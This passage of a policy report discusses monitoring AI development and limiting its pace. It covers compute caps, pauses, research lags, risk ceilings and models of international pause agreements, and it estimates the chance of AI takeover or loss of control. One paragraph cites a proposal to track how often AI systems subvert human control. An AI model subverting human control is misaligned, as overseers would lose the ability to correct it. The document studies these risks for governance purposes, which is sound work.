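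The summary is mainly useful to people who want to know whether a developer used their work. For example, a newspaper can look for its own website in the list. Developers can describe data they bought in fairly general terms, which protects trade secrets but hides some of the most valuable material.

The summary is a poor measure of growth. The template's highest size category for text is more than 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that increased its training text from 12 trillion to 120 trillion tokens could tick the same box both times. The summary also does not show how good the data was or how thoroughly the developer removed instructions for making weapons. A regulator worried about those instructions would need a confidential description of the filtering and a way to test whether it worked.

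### Reports on automated research

Algorithms are even harder to monitor. A developer that published its best methods would give them to its rivals, and an official who received them in confidence might not know how much they would improve the next model. It is more practical to ask how developers produce new methods, especially how much of the work AI systems do. If AI can do most AI research, algorithmic efficiency could start to improve much faster.

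*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, including how much of a company's research spending goes to computers rather than people, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. IFP recommends that companies share information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress require them to be transparent about how they manage those risks. In December 2026 these were still proposals.

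Companies have published some relevant results. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models improved on an open problem in AI safety by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. This is striking, but it is one project, run by the company that sells the models. IFP thinks governments need more than companies' private studies.

Reports would need common definitions. IFP distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, from research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of the code at one company, but people choose every experiment. At another company, AI writes half the code and chooses most of the experiments. A report that covered only code would make the first company look more automated, though the second might be closer to doing research without people.

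Detailed figures on spending and staff could reveal a company's plans, so it might make sense to give them to a regulator in confidence and publish industry totals later. Companies could still classify borderline work however suited them, and a regulator would need occasional audits or staff interviews to detect this.

These reports would cover algorithmic progress, which hardware records don't show. Suppose automated research raised the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. After one year, a developer with the same chips would have three times as much effective compute as officials expected, with no change in the chip registry, electricity meter readings or cloud bills.

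## Limiting the pace of development

A government that monitors AI development may conclude that development is going too fast to be safe. It could then limit the pace, which means delaying when anyone builds an AI system above a given level of capability.

### The employees' letter and the US response

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that prompted IFP's 23 recommendations. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of the month.

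The signatories wanted a government to be able to slow development if it ever had to. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They also acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

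The AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged AI companies to agree among themselves on a common pace of development.

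*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China, and that Congress is divided. His administration has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These commitments may make development safer, but they do not limit its pace.

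The government has delayed some finished models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither step limited the training of later models.

Anthropic has since voluntarily slowed down a little. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment with human values (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

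Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any proof of the delay. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and it has already withdrawn one pledge to pause. A government that wanted a dependable limit would therefore have to write it into law and send auditors to check compliance.

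### Five kinds of limit

Proposals to limit the pace of development differ mainly in what they restrict. One proposal, a cap on training compute, is part of the international restraint that Barnett describes. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the other four in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The figures in that publication are examples. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control to AI.

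| Limit | Example of a rule | What auditors have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Chips and training runs | Better algorithms achieve more under the same cap |
| Pause | All compute serves customers for a set time | That nobody trains a stronger model | Progress may jump when it ends |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for safety research | What each company uses its chips for | Safety research can also make models more capable |
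| Research lag | AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use | Little effect until AI does much of the research |
| Risk ceiling | At most 1 per cent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

A fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. Once the largest runs reached the cap, effective compute could grow only through better algorithms, at about threefold a year instead of 15-fold. But companies could use their remaining chips to experiment with better algorithms, which might raise that rate.

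The AI Futures Project would start with a pause if dangerous capabilities were close, because a pause is the simplest limit to enforce. The project sees this as a stopgap until a better rule is ready. During the pause, engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies could prepare training data for later.

Requiring AI companies to use minimum shares of their chips for customers and safety research would let development continue slowly. A company with a million chips would use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for safety research, leaving 50,000 for making its models more capable. It could evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and buying it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and training on customers' data.

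Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used compute allotted to safety research to improve its models would then be paying for work that helped its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative about their newest models. The AI Futures Project suggests initially allotting about 5 per cent of compute to safety research and letting auditors approve some exceptions.

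A research lag is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If a company finishes a better model every three months, a nine-month lag would require its researchers to work with a model from three generations back. Customers would get each new model before the researchers could use it, so the public would have time to discover its faults. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the lag would do little to slow research.

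Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a new model every three months, 14 days is about 15 per cent of the time between models, so Anthropic's rule probably slows the company very little. A 90-day wait would keep researchers about one generation behind the newest model.

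Under a risk ceiling, several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the risk it will create in the coming period. The government would average their estimates. A company near the ceiling could slow down or switch to a safer method and continue. The AI Futures Project considers this the best kind of limit if assessors can do the job well.

The example ceiling of 1 per cent a month still allows a lot of risk. If three companies each ran that risk, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent over 18 months and 60 per cent over 30 months. The AI Futures Project calls 1 per cent a month enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose 1 per cent because it thinks the United States could not get the risk much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

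The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all favour trying a mild version now. Some years earlier, in a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

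### Whether a risk ceiling can meet a deadline

A government that slows its own companies may want to promise that risk will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a foreign rival to take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows that the government can't guarantee both unless it knows that safety research is productive enough.

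Gan's example covers development from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. A rival would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so development may take at most 30 months. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan uses them as a scenario rather than a forecast.

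Gan measures danger as a monthly hazard rate. The ceiling is 0.049 for three companies together, which means a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month. The first model is well below it. Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would have a hazard rate of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month.

Safety research therefore has to reduce the last model's hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If a company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months in the scenario, and the whole reduction would take about 17.2 months, within the 30-month limit. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take about 34 months, which is too late. To meet the limit, safety research would need to be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, times as productive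 as assumed.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Months per halving | Minimum months to reach the ceiling | Can the government keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 17 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 4.3 | 25 | Yes, but only just |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 29 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 34 | No |

If productivity is below 0.57, no combination of pauses and shares is enough to keep the promise. Productivity slightly above 0.57 may not be enough either, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the model.

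Gan found a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original pace while continuing the safety research. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the same development work takes 12.5 per cent of the company's compute instead of 50 per cent. At 0.69, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services. If the government can be sure that productivity is at least 1, another plan would reduce that loss to about 4 per cent.

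Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. The 75 per cent is also disputed. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the chance at full speed were 25 per cent and the ceiling stayed the same, the last model would need only about 3.6 halvings, and a productivity of 0.35 might be enough. A government that then chose a stricter ceiling would face the original problem again.

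Minimum shares avoid this conflict because they fix the dates and leave the level of risk uncertain. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If a company cut its capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of its compute, that research would initially slow to about a third of its speed, and the 18-month period would lengthen to about 33 months. Any safety results that also improved the models would shorten the period.

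A slower pace helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, half the danger comes from operating powerful models and half from the steps to more powerful ones. Slower development adds months of operation but doesn't change the number of steps. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A research lag would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

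### How long two rivals can pause together

An agreement between two countries to stop could last longer than a pause by one, because neither would gain on the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines when such an agreement would break down. In its scenario, the leader is six months ahead. If only the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

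During a joint pause by two countries, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A rival that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited until month 24, it would have far more computing power and would need only 5.74 months. The other country would then have less than half as much time to discover the cheating and respond.

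Gan uses a game to work out when the agreement fails. Each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 unless the other side finds out in time, in which case both race and it gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

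Inspectors have to work harder to reach that 32 per cent as the catch-up time shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 − 1), so it will not spend more than that on monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
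| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, so in this example the countries can cooperate until then. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If it cost twice as much, they would never start. Cheaper ways of checking chips and data centres could therefore add about a year to an agreement. Cooperation would end earlier, at month 10.9, if a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering the cheating.

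Countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. In the example, it extends cooperation to month 25.5.

Closely matched rivals would find an agreement harder to keep. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. There would be no agreement at the original monitoring cost, but there could be one at half that cost.

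These dates depend on Gan's illustrative values. His model of technical progress uses the same 75 per cent chance of catastrophe as the first paper, but in the game the chance is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. When he uses the scenario's own risks in the game, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, cooperation ends almost immediately.

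The game also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, but in Gan's simulation the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the final level of capability first. Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would miss about two-thirds of attempts. The more dependable result is that the time available to respond shrinks as compute grows, even if nobody's models improve.

### Whether pace limits help with slow harm

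These limits are meant to prevent a sudden, irreversible catastrophe. The AI Futures Project mentions job loss and social disruption only in a footnote, as further reasons to slow down. Its risk ceiling would not cover them, because assessors would estimate the chance of an AI takeover, and a gradual fall in junior hiring is not a single event whose chance they could estimate.

Some of these limits could make slow harm worse. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 per cent of a company's compute. A 70 per cent minimum would increase that by more than half, and a pause that reserved all compute for customers would more than double it. With more capacity to sell, companies would probably cut prices, and more people would come to depend on AI. Cheaper access to existing models wouldn't help a school whose pupils use AI to avoid thinking.

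A delay can help when the harm comes from abilities that AI does not yet have. Suppose a new generation of models will reduce hiring in some occupation, and a working rule will take effect eight years after the harm starts. A one-year pause alone delays both the harm and the rule by a year, so workers still go unprotected for eight years. If officials use the pause to collect data on who uses AI and to draft the law, and this shortens the later work by two years, the unprotected period falls to six years.

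Officials could often do their work on slow harm without a pause in development, so a pace limit is worth considering mainly when they have a specific task that they can't finish in time. Restricting the use that causes the harm, such as AI tutors in primary schools, would usually cost less and be more likely to work.

### Lost benefits

Slower development delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he went into AI because he thought it could speed up medical research.

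People who fear extinction reply that even a very small reduction in risk is worth a delay. Suppose that a one-year pause causes 100,000 deaths because treatments arrive later. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the pause would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.00125 percentage points. But nobody can measure so small a change, and Gan's results show that a badly designed delay can raise the risk.

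The reply is weaker for slow harm, which rarely threatens everyone's life. A government that delayed AI to protect jobs would have to weigh the wages saved against the treatments and cheaper services people would miss. Restricting only new frontier models, as Barnett suggests, would reduce these losses.

### Foreign rivals

China may not slow down if the United States does. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because China relies on American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely.

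An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. The United States could use the time to protect its models from theft, and speed up again if China came close to catching up. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Together, these points are a good reply to the claim that any slowdown hands China victory, though they support a delay of months rather than years.

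The kind of limit also matters. Gan's second paper estimates the worldwide chance of catastrophe if the rival keeps racing.

| What the leading country does | Worldwide chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 per cent |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 per cent |
| Limits capability research to 5 per cent of compute and gives safety 25 per cent | 41 per cent |
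| Imposes a research lag | 87 per cent |
| Imposes a risk ceiling | 97 per cent |

The lag and the ceiling do badly because they slow the leader late, when models are most dangerous, and a less careful rival can then catch up. The AI Futures Project's preferred option has the worst result in this table. But these results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the danger continues until both countries reach that level, the chance is 79 per cent.

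### Power over compute

Whoever can tell companies how to use their chips has power over one of the world's most important industries. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who said of Amodei's essay, "It's Skynet with a press office." Le Pogam argues that Amodei's plan would fail if the regulator failed, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

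The risk of abuse is greatest where officials have the most discretion. Under a risk ceiling, a government could press assessors to find that a company it disliked was too dangerous, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and notes that a rule on shares of compute applies equally to every company. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but investigators could compare the company's records with the share set by law.

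The independence of the people who test AI models is hard to guarantee. In November 2026, officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office at its request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a president's staff can influence these testers, they might also influence a decision to halt a company's training. A legislature could reduce this risk by using several assessors whom the government can't dismiss at will, letting companies appeal quickly to a court, and making every order expire unless officials justify it again.

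Le Pogam's worry about large companies also applies to the simpler rules. A company with hundreds of millions of users could meet a 70 per cent minimum for customers fairly easily, but a new laboratory with no product would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. Exempting small companies would solve this, but the exemption would have to end before they became large enough to train dangerous models.

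### Unused chips and the end of a limit

The supply of chips can keep growing while the pace of development is limited. When the limit ends, companies can put all the computing power they have gained into development at once, and progress may be faster than before. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger danger under a long international agreement than under a short national limit.

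In Gan's first model, a company has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause at the start. If the company goes back to using half of its compute for capability research, it completes 18 months of development in about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the final AI model by only about five months, and officials have less time to react to each new AI model along the way.

In the model, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company develops faster afterwards and spends less time operating each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance. The model assumes that each step up in capability is equally risky however quickly a company takes it. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, faster development after the pause could cancel the benefit.

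A company can switch chips from customers' work back to training, so keeping them busy does not remove the problem. A government can instead end the limit in stages. In Gan's example, a company that used only an eighth of its compute for capability research after the pause would develop at the original pace, which would preserve the full 12-month delay. Officials could start with that share and raise it as safety tests allowed, but they would still need the auditors who had enforced the pause.
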